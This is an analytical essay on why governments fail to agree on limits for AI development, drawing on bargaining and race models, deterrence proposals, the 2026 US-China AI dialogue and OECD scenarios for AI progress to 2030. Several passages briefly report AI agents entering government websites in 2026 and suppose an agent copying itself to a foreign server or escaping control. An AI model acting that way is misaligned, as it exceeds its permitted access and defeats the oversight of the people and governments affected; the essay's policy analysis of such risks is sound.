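States can also share the same beliefs and still fail to cooperate because those beliefs are too vague. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips bought at €0.10 each and up to ten more bought at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, a "catastrophe" cost every member a large sum.

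In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips and the catastrophe cost each student €15. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. They then chose what to contribute, after which a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain values.

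| Version | Average contribution per group | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, known loss | 151 chips | Eight avoided the catastrophe |
| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 156 chips | All ten avoided it |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 77 chips | Catastrophe certain in nine, 93% likely in one |
| Both uncertain | 80 chips | Catastrophe certain in seven, 80–91% likely in three |

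Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference. Their incentives explain why. If the threshold is 150 chips and the nine other members contribute 15 each, the last member can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes nature as enforcing an agreement in such cases. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The chip costs the buyer €1 and is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone prefers that someone else buy it.

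The uncertainty also changed how people negotiated. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but about four fifths of them then contributed less than they had pledged. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to limit warming to 2°C, but then pledged too little to achieve it.

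Reducing uncertainty, without eliminating it, may be enough for cooperation to succeed. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. With the payoffs of the first experiment, an expensive chip would pay for itself only if the range were narrower than about 16 chips.

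These experiments are limited evidence about states. The students played once, for small sums, and all had the same resources. States negotiate for years, differ greatly in power, and can punish each other. Contributions to avoiding an AI disaster may not add up like poker chips, because a single laboratory could cross a dangerous line however much everyone else held back. Most importantly, all the students in a group knew the same range and the same odds, so the experiments tested shared uncertainty rather than disagreement.

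Governments may not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as they agree fairly precisely on which capability would make it likely. But even specialists can't yet say which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, and that milestone is much easier to define than a system that could escape human control.

### When nobody knows who will gain

Uncertainty about who would win can help negotiators. In the example of the prize, if both states think their chances are even, each demands at least 4, so both accept an even split. If they agree that State A has a 70% chance, a deal is still possible, but State A rejects an even split and wants at least 6. Many international rules treat states equally on paper, such as by setting the same limit on training for everyone, and a state accepts such a rule more easily if it doesn't know whether it would be ahead without the rule.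 Economists call this the veil of uncertainty.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in a model of two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. If the winner has raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be terrible for both states. Each state weighs the harm from this catastrophe against the value of winning safely.

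According to the formulas, if two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest that depends heavily on speed, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A mutual pause is then stable only if both states consider the catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. With more uncertainty, racing raises the chance only to 68%, and the required ratio falls to about 0.8. Reducing the advantage of victory by 30% has almost the same effect.

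Even a stable pause depends on trust. In the model, a state would pause whatever its rival did only if it considered the catastrophe about nine times as bad as winning is good. With more uncertainty, that threshold fell to about twice as bad. When the states are unequal, the leader can be content to pause while the state behind it sees the pause as its only chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues say their uncertainty is partly about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes the winner depend less on who is ahead and who takes fewer precautions. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of uncertainty over who will win, not of doubt that AI will advance. The model also treats how bad a catastrophe would be as known and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work, so it doesn't describe A and B. Two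 of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can control it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about fear. Suppose State A is sure that State B will soon deploy a dangerous system, whatever State A does. State A then faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so only the prize affects its decision. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race and only increases the range of cases in which states deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good.

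The two models differ mainly in when the states choose. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states decide whether to race, as they do in a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that Tan discusses. Tan assumes that the race has begun and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Tan's conclusion is weaker if a state can still influence its rival or coming second is tolerable. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize removes the incentive to deploy recklessly. If both models are roughly right, a shared fear of AI is much more useful before a race than during one.

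### Information about a rival's progress

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know how far ahead or behind they are.

In one model of an AI race, each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of caution. A team has more reason to skimp on safety if it would hate to see a rival win. It has less reason to do so when skill varies widely between teams, because caution then rarely decides the race.

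For two teams that regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and a maximum skill of 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's skill. The chance rises to 50% if each team knows only its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to try to win. It rises to about 52% if both teams know both skills. In that case, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but two teams that know they are close both cut corners.

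When rival AI teams are less hostile and skill matters little, it can be safer for them to know each other's skill levels than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

Sharing information about capabilities can help in Fearon's argument and add to the danger in this race because the parties have different options. Fearon's states can make a deal, and knowing each other's strength helps them find one. The teams in the race can only choose how careful to be. Governments might therefore do well to exchange information about capabilities as part of a negotiation, while leaks during an unrestrained race could make both sides hurry. Neither argument is a reason to hide evidence of danger. The race model concerns information about who is ahead, and a team that learned that carelessness was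 more dangerous than it had thought would have reason to take more care.

### Deterrence also depends on beliefs

A state that can't buy or negotiate a limit might try to impose one with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes such a system, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each state refrains from building superintelligence because its rivals would derail the project, with covert sabotage or cyberattacks if possible and missiles if necessary.

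Such a threat is credible only if the state making it thinks the project is dangerous enough to justify the risks of an attack. Suppose that attacking a rival's most advanced project would prevent half of the loss of 20, and that the risk of retaliation is equivalent to a loss of 3 for the attacker. State A, which puts the probability of the loss at 0.40, values the attack at 4 and would carry it out. State B puts the probability at 0.05, so it values the attack at only 0.5 and would not. Adding the 0.6 at which State B values protection against bullying raises its total to 1.1, which is still less than 3. Deterrence would therefore restrain State B but leave State A free to continue.

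It might not restrain State B either. State B doesn't have to share State A's fears to be deterred, but it has to know that State A is sincere. If it thinks the warnings are a trick to slow down a competitor, it will carry on with its project, and State A will attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it. They also worry that a government could misjudge where its rival was training a new model and attack the wrong data centre.

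Deterrence would probably not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to reduce the need for large data centres, which would leave attackers with fewer obvious targets. If developers also learned to defend themselves against sabotage and cyberattacks, attackers would have only missiles left, and threatening to use them could lead to nuclear war. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too, and they can't tell which is more dangerous.

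If State B came to share State A's estimate of 0.40, both states' threats would be credible. But each state would also gain 3 from the joint policy without any payment, so they would need threats mainly to discourage cheating.

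## Whether expectations or interests explain the lack of agreement

Governments with different forecasts of AI progress usually have different interests too, so when they fail to agree, it is hard to tell which difference was the cause. The United States has the leading companies and expects to profit from them, while most other countries have to get their AI from abroad. Diplomats from any of these countries could cite a forecast to support a position their country would have taken anyway because of its interests.

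### Nagar and Eaves's argument

In May 2026, Nagar and Eaves wrote in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that most governments have called for some kind of international engagement on AI but have taken very little concrete action together. Their commitments from the New Delhi summit are voluntary, and enforcement of earlier ones from Seoul has been shaky. Nagar and Eaves accept that interests and values are part of the reason, since Europe wants to regulate frontier models and the United States prefers lighter regulation. But they think most writers neglect "epistemics", meaning disagreement about what AI is.

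Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Some people hear "AI" and think of ChatGPT, others think of superintelligence, and others of the ordinary machine-learning software that companies have used for years. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the word to "vehicle", which covers cars, trucks and every other form of transport. A delegation worried about credit scoring and one worried about machines that design weapons could draft a text on "AI safety" together without noticing at first that they want different treaties.

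Nagar and Eaves give more weight to disagreement about the speed and scale of change. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a "nontrivial but modest" effect on the economy, mostly in some white-collar work and over decades. Dario Amodei expects it to transform nearly every part of society very soon. Governments that agree with Acemoglu and governments that agree with Amodei will want different things from a negotiation, as States A and B do.

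This is plausible, but Acemoglu and Amodei both work in the United States and neither speaks for a government. Their dispute shows that informed people disagree about AI within a single country. To blame different expectations for a failure between countries, one would have to show that the governments themselves had different expectations and would have reached an agreement if their expectations had matched.

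### The case for interests

The rival explanation is that countries take positions that serve their interests, then choose forecasts that suit those positions. On this view, the country with the best AI companies resists limits because it would lose the most from them. Countries that are behind ask for access to models and chips and a say in the rules.

The speeches of Trump and Xi fit the view that interests explain the lack of agreement well. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He praised open-source AI and offered to help developing countries. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and would not allow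 "any form of globalist regulation". Regardless of when AGI arrives, China gains users and allies if poorer countries build on its open models, and the United States keeps its lead if nobody restrains it.

Some states may benefit from the lack of agreement. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as swing states between competing systems of AI governance. Because AI models are hard to explain, regulators rely on certification, audits and disclosure, and the swing states can use their influence over these to bargain. They delay and hedge, align with different powers on different issues, and act as intermediaries between rival norms. A government that benefits from this role has no urgent reason to settle who is right about AI.

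The claim that governments choose forecasts to suit their policies is harder to test. Such *motivated forecasting* need not be dishonest. A government that dislikes regulation will naturally find the sceptics persuasive, and the European Commission may likewise have welcomed a forecast that made its data centres look urgent. One sign of motivated forecasting would be a government that changed its description of AI but kept its policy. Trump's administration comes close. In August 2025 one of his advisers called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and by November 2026 Trump was calling AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. The administration opposed binding international limits both times. But a very large transformation can still be slow, so the two statements don't strictly conflict.

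The interest-based explanation can fit almost any outcome, which weakens it. If the United States had championed a strict treaty, a cynic could have said that it wanted to stop other countries from catching up. The explanation is useful only if it rules out some outcomes in advance.

### What should happen when beliefs converge

If expectations are the main obstacle, governments should find it easier to agree on limits as their forecasts converge, even if the same country stays ahead. If interests are the main obstacle, converging forecasts should make little difference, but a country's position should change when it gains or loses a lead.

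Different expectations and different interests can also combine to prevent agreement. In the joint policy that States A and B were negotiating, each state pays 1, and the policy prevents half of a loss of 20 only if both adopt it. Suppose State A now has the leading AI companies and would also lose a lead worth 5 under the policy. Its total cost is 6, but its expected benefit at a probability of 0.40 is still 4. State B, at a probability of 0.05, expects a benefit of 0.5 for its cost of 1. Their combined cost of 7 exceeds their combined expected benefit of 4.5, so no side payment can make the deal worthwhile for both.

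| | State A has no lead to lose | State A would lose a lead worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| State A at 0.40, State B at 0.05 | Joint benefit 4.5, cost 2: a deal if A pays B | Joint benefit 4.5, cost 7: no deal |
| Both states at 0.40 | Joint benefit 8, cost 2: a deal without payment | Joint benefit 8, cost 7: a deal if B pays A |

Either change would make a deal possible, so no percentage of the failure can be assigned to belief. If the lead were more valuable, interests alone would prevent a deal. For example, if it were worth 7, the joint cost would be 9, and the states would fail to agree even if both put the probability at 0.40.

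The value of a lead can depend on how likely a state thinks rapid progress is. Suppose State A's lead is worth 12.5 if progress is rapid and nothing otherwise. At a probability of 0.40, the lead is worth 5, as before, and State A would lose 2 by accepting the policy without payment. If State A raised its estimate to 0.80, its expected benefit from the policy would double to 8, but it would give up a lead worth 10 and still bear the cost of 1, for a net loss of 3. State A would be more worried about rapid progress but less willing to limit it. An observer who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that State A didn't take AI seriously.

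### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

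Britain's stated reason suggests that its government took dangerous capabilities more seriously than the drafters did, which supports Nagar and Eaves. But Britain also had good reason to stay close to a new American president, and refusing served that interest too.

The American refusal is harder to explain by a change in expectations. The United States joined the summit statements at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The evidence for rapid progress was stronger by the Paris summit, but Washington moved away from joint commitments. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) dates a general turn towards winning a "global AI race" to the start of 2025, when Trump took office. The simplest interest-based explanation also fits poorly, because the United States had the same companies and much the same lead before and after the inauguration. The inauguration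 changed who decided what the national interest was. The explanation therefore has to include ideology and domestic coalitions, as Nagar and Eaves allow when they mention values.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and Britain both endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The governments still disagreed about the future of AI, but they could all accept a text with only voluntary commitments. The number of signatures on a summit declaration is therefore a poor measure of agreement about AI, and a missing signature may only mean that a government disliked the wording.

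The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is an even weaker test of the two explanations. When the UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, members decided that each meeting would end with a summary by its co-chairs. No government had to accept a limit, so the absence of one does not show that negotiations failed. Kratsios had also told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, which ruled out the strongest possible result well before delegates in Geneva could compare their forecasts.

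### Reactions to the 2026 incidents

In 2026 governments received some of the same alarming evidence at about the same time. AI agents belonging to OpenAI entered an Australian government portal and several US government websites, and reports of similar behaviour at other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The incidents were relevant to whether developers can control their systems, which is one of the beliefs behind a timeline, but they provided little evidence about when AGI would arrive.

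If disbelief in the danger had been the main obstacle, these incidents should have brought governments closer to binding limits, but they mostly led to milder measures. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord, the European Commission announced partnerships and a meeting with the laboratories, and American and Chinese leaders agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these measures would greatly reduce the leading country's lead.

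Americans also drew opposite conclusions from the year's evidence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, doubted that people could stay in control of a superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

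Bessent's claim is hard to reconcile with incidents in which an American company's agents entered American government websites. The claim looks like motivated reasoning, because he uses evidence of danger to argue for the policy he already supported. Still, Ansari and Bessent serve the same country, so national interests alone can't explain their disagreement. They may differ in what they believe, what they value or whose support they need.

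### The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue

The closest thing to a direct test is the AI talks between the United States and China, the two countries with the most powerful AI. The talks began as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

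Xi was in Washington for a state visit that week. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured remark at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi did not ask for slower development. If Trump described China's position accurately, the two governments agreed that neither of them should slow down.

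The United States and China announced almost the same result in different words. The White House called it a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents.

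The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not confirmed this.

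The two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents even though they couldn't agree on what to call the technology, which is evidence against the definitional part of Nagar and Eaves's argument. Their disagreement over definitions may become a problem again when they have to use the channel. They did not say which incidents would justify a warning, what information they would share or when the channel would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). If an AI agent copies itself to a server in another country, officials who think of AI as dangerous software and officials who think of it as an emerging superintelligence might disagree about whether to contact the other government.

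CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Bessent suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing called the dialogue an important pathway but still wanted the United Nations to have the central role. Both governments would want to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists even if they disagreed completely about AGI.

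In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue between the United States and China should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, which he attributed to interests that would not always coincide and approaches that would not always converge. He did not mention different forecasts of AI progress.

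On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition.

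The military understanding is much less solid than the September agreement. VOA notes that neither government put it in a written statement. The Chinese government's news agency quoted Xi speaking only in general terms about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The idea is also not new, since Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

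Trump softened his tone after the trip. According to Frudd, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announced some joint guardrails. But he ruled out regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The incidents may have changed his mind a little about the danger, but he still objected to what limits would cost.

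| Measure | Cost to the leading country | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Very small | Both governments accept it, but the details are open |
| Exchange of testing methods | Small, if companies can keep their secrets | Bessent expects it |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Some speed in combat | Bessent describes an understanding that neither government has put in writing |
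| More advanced chips for China | Part of the lead | The United States has tightened its controls |
| Slower development | Possibly much of the lead | Trump rejects it, and Xi has not proposed it |

The two governments have made less progress on measures that would require the leader to give up more. Interests would explain this pattern, but so would different expectations, because even a sceptical government can justify a measure that requires little sacrifice. The chip controls are better evidence that interests explain the lack of agreement. The United States wants China to have fewer advanced chips, while China wants to get more or make its own, and a shared forecast of rapid progress would probably make both governments want the chips more.

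Including the dialogue in the trade talks might still help the two governments agree on AI. In September they also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Negotiators who already trade tariffs for coal could in principle offer trade terms in return for a concession on AI. Neither government has announced such an exchange.

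UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which bdnews24's *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

The American hosts have left little room for a broader agreement at the G20 summit. They cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and made technological innovation one of the summit's main themes, alongside deregulation and energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. This suggests that Washington expects such bodies to constrain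 American companies. If it only doubted their usefulness, it could let others build them and stay out.

### What officials believe in private

Public statements can't settle how much expectations matter, because officials may tailor what they say to influence others. Anonymous surveys of officials could reduce this problem. Researchers have repeatedly surveyed AI specialists and forecasters about timelines, but have rarely put the same questions to the ministers, legislators and negotiators who make AI policy. Most existing polls of officials cover one country and are about regulation or jobs. None of the well-known ones provides comparable forecasts from officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and New Delhi.

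The lack of data on what governments expect weakens Nagar and Eaves's case considerably, because an observer has to infer a government's expectations from its policies and then use those expectations to explain the same policies. For example, an observer might infer that India expects slow change because it funds small models and skills, then explain that funding by India's expectation of slow change. This reasoning is circular unless there is other evidence of the expectation, such as a dated forecast in a budget. The interest-based explanation has the same problem to a lesser degree, since outsiders can observe who has the chips and the companies.

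Surveys of specialists are a poor substitute for evidence of what policymakers expect. The median AI researcher may expect full automation decades from now while a minister's closest adviser expects it in three years, or the reverse. Even within a government, the few people who negotiate with China may not share the views of the legislature that would have to approve a treaty.

A survey could ask officials in several countries how likely they think one defined capability is by a given date. To learn whether beliefs affect policy, researchers could also show randomly chosen officials different expert forecasts and then ask whether they would support a limit on training. If officials who saw a faster forecast were no more willing to accept a limit, expectations would probably matter less than Nagar and Eaves think. If American officials became less willing and Indian officials more willing,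 that would suggest that forecasts matter but that their effect depends on each country's position.

### How much belief can explain

Different expectations probably explain a small part of why the United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. Leaders of both countries describe AI as revolutionary and acknowledge that people could lose control of it. They disagree about chips and international institutions, where one country's gain is often the other's loss. If either government became convinced that superintelligence was close, it could easily become more determined to build it first.

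Beliefs about whether anyone could control the winner's superintelligence may still matter a great deal to both governments. A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would have much less reason to protect its lead. The mild response to the 2026 incidents suggests that neither government has reached that conclusion, or that neither trusts the other to act on it.

Expectations probably explain more about the rest of the world. Governments without frontier laboratories have little to lose if the leaders slow down, and if they feared superintelligence within a few years, it would be in their interest to demand limits on American and Chinese companies. Most of them instead ask for chips, models, training and a role in decision-making. Some may think the leaders would ignore a demand for limits, and others may fear losing access by making one. But governments would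 also make these requests if they thought AI would spread slowly and their main danger was being left behind.

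## How international assessments arrive at a shared range of scenarios

A government that won't publish its own forecast of AI progress can still cite someone else's. International bodies now produce AI assessments for governments to share, and several of these assessments present a *scenario range*, a set of futures considered plausible, usually without estimating each one's likelihood. The most detailed account of how experts arrive at one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They conclude that the evidence available up to October 2025 can't rule out any of them.

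### How the OECD built its four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues, who work for the OECD, read the research and interviewed experts to look for the unknowns that matter most to AI progress. One is how long companies can keep training larger models. They cite an estimate that by about 2030 a training run could be 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, after which electricity would start to limit growth. Such a run might need 6 gigawatts, almost a third of what all US data centres used at the time of the estimate.

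They are also unsure how much AI will speed up its own development. In two sets of randomised trials, programmers with AI assistants worked 26% and 30% faster. In another, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had helped them. Those trials used tools from 2025 or earlier. They also do not know whether training models to reason will improve their performance beyond mathematics and code, where this training works best because a computer can check the answers.

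AI progress continues or accelerates if most of these uncertainties turn out well for developers, and slows or stalls if they turn out badly. A slowdown could have non-technical causes, such as investors losing interest, the public rejecting AI, or governments restricting it, deliberately or by accident.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the results using nine OECD indicators of AI capability: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including how well a system monitors its own reasoning), learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human ability. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine, and the scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

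| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 | What people still do | Indicator levels | Length of coding task (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors | Write detailed prompts, supply context, check the results | 2–3 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days, including using a computer as an assistant | Define the tasks and review important decisions | 2–4 | 2 days |
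| Progress continues | Many professional tasks of about a month, if they are purely digital | Set goals and limits | 3–4 | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Nearly all cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals that the AI can revise | Collaborate where necessary | 4–5 | More than a month |

Even in the fastest scenario, most robots are worse than people at physical work, except those built for a particular job. Hobbs and colleagues treat AGI as a variant of this scenario in which AI reaches human level on all nine indicators, including robotics. This is stricter than the usual definition, which covers only cognitive work. Superintelligence is a second variant. The slower scenarios have six more, such as "Forgetful AI", in which AI can carry out long tasks but can't durably learn anything new.

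Each scenario has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easiest drugs. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020. These precedents make all four scenarios easier to imagine, but they don't help anyone tell which one AI is following.

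### The arithmetic behind the task lengths

The task lengths in the table come from METR's time horizons. For software, Hobbs and colleagues start from a horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. They do the same for six other kinds of task, with very different results. If current trends continue to mid-2030, AI could use a computer on its own for tasks of more than a month, but drive a car for only about a day without human help.

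They acknowledge that the 10% reduction is "relatively arbitrary", and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 instead of 2030. With a 3% reduction it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it would arrive in 2037. They used these curves to illustrate the scenarios, and relied more on the research literature and the interviews.

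The units are also easy to misread. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. Their 24 days are therefore full 24-hour days, equal to about 14 working weeks of 40 hours. A planner who took them for eight-hour working days would underestimate the task length by a factor of three.

Some of the paper's numbers were out of date when it was published in February 2026. By December 2025, the longest horizon had passed the level at which the stalling scenario stops, and by February it was about 12 hours. The OECD's fastest curve, counted from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, does not reach 12 hours until about the end of 2026.

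This doesn't refute the stalling scenario as a whole, because software is one of AI's strongest areas and the horizon is weak evidence about memory or robots. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. That plateau would be much higher than the one they described.

### Why the OECD gives no probabilities

The nine interviewed experts included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight worked at universities in Britain, Canada, Chile, Ireland, Japan, Sweden and the United States, and one worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. None worked for a frontier AI company or an institution in China, India or Africa. Hobbs and colleagues asked them what level of performance they expected by 2030, what AI would still be unable to do, and what evidence pointed each way. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

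Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain, and the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Still, when asked about 2030, the experts described performance that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios. Some also found the accelerating scenario or superintelligence plausible by then, some found a halt plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

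This information is in a late chapter and an annex. The executive summary, which is as far as many officials will read, describes the four scenarios only as plausible. Nine interviews are too few to support percentages, but Hobbs and colleagues could have said at the start that the experts found the two middle scenarios more likely.

A scenario qualified for inclusion if there was not enough evidence to discount it. A future with a 2% chance can meet that standard as easily as one with a 50% chance, so State B, which gives rapid progress a 5% chance, would have no reason to object to including it.

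### Which governments took part

The OECD has merged its work on AI with that of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which also includes countries outside the OECD. China belongs to neither organisation. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine delegations for their "invaluable insights": Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States, an OECD member, is not among them, but neither are France, Germany and Japan. A delegation may be missing because it objected, had nothing to add or lacked the time to read a draft, and a delegation could send helpful comments without accepting the result.

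This is a working paper that gives its writers' opinions, and the OECD asks readers not to report it as the official view of the organisation or of any OECD or GPAI member country. Yet the executive summary begins with the statement that "the OECD has developed" the scenarios, and the OECD presents them on its website as a baseline for analysing future developments. A minister can therefore cite them as the OECD's scenarios, and another can correctly object that the OECD has never adopted them.

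### How the range reached the International AI Safety Report

The four scenarios reached a wider audience the same month through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired. Governments launched this series at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit.

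Early editions of the International AI Safety Report already said that AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team used the OECD's four scenarios to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. In their summary, they reduced these to three: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They wrote that shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and that AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

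This shorter version combines a plateau and a slowdown into one possibility, although the OECD's coding tasks are twelve times as long in the slowdown as in the plateau. An education ministry might respond very differently to an AI that can do half a day's work than to one that can do more than a week's.

The two groups also helped each other. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed the Safety Report's chair and thank its writing team, naming five members. The Safety Report therefore shows that more experts were willing to use the range, but it isn't an independent check of the range.

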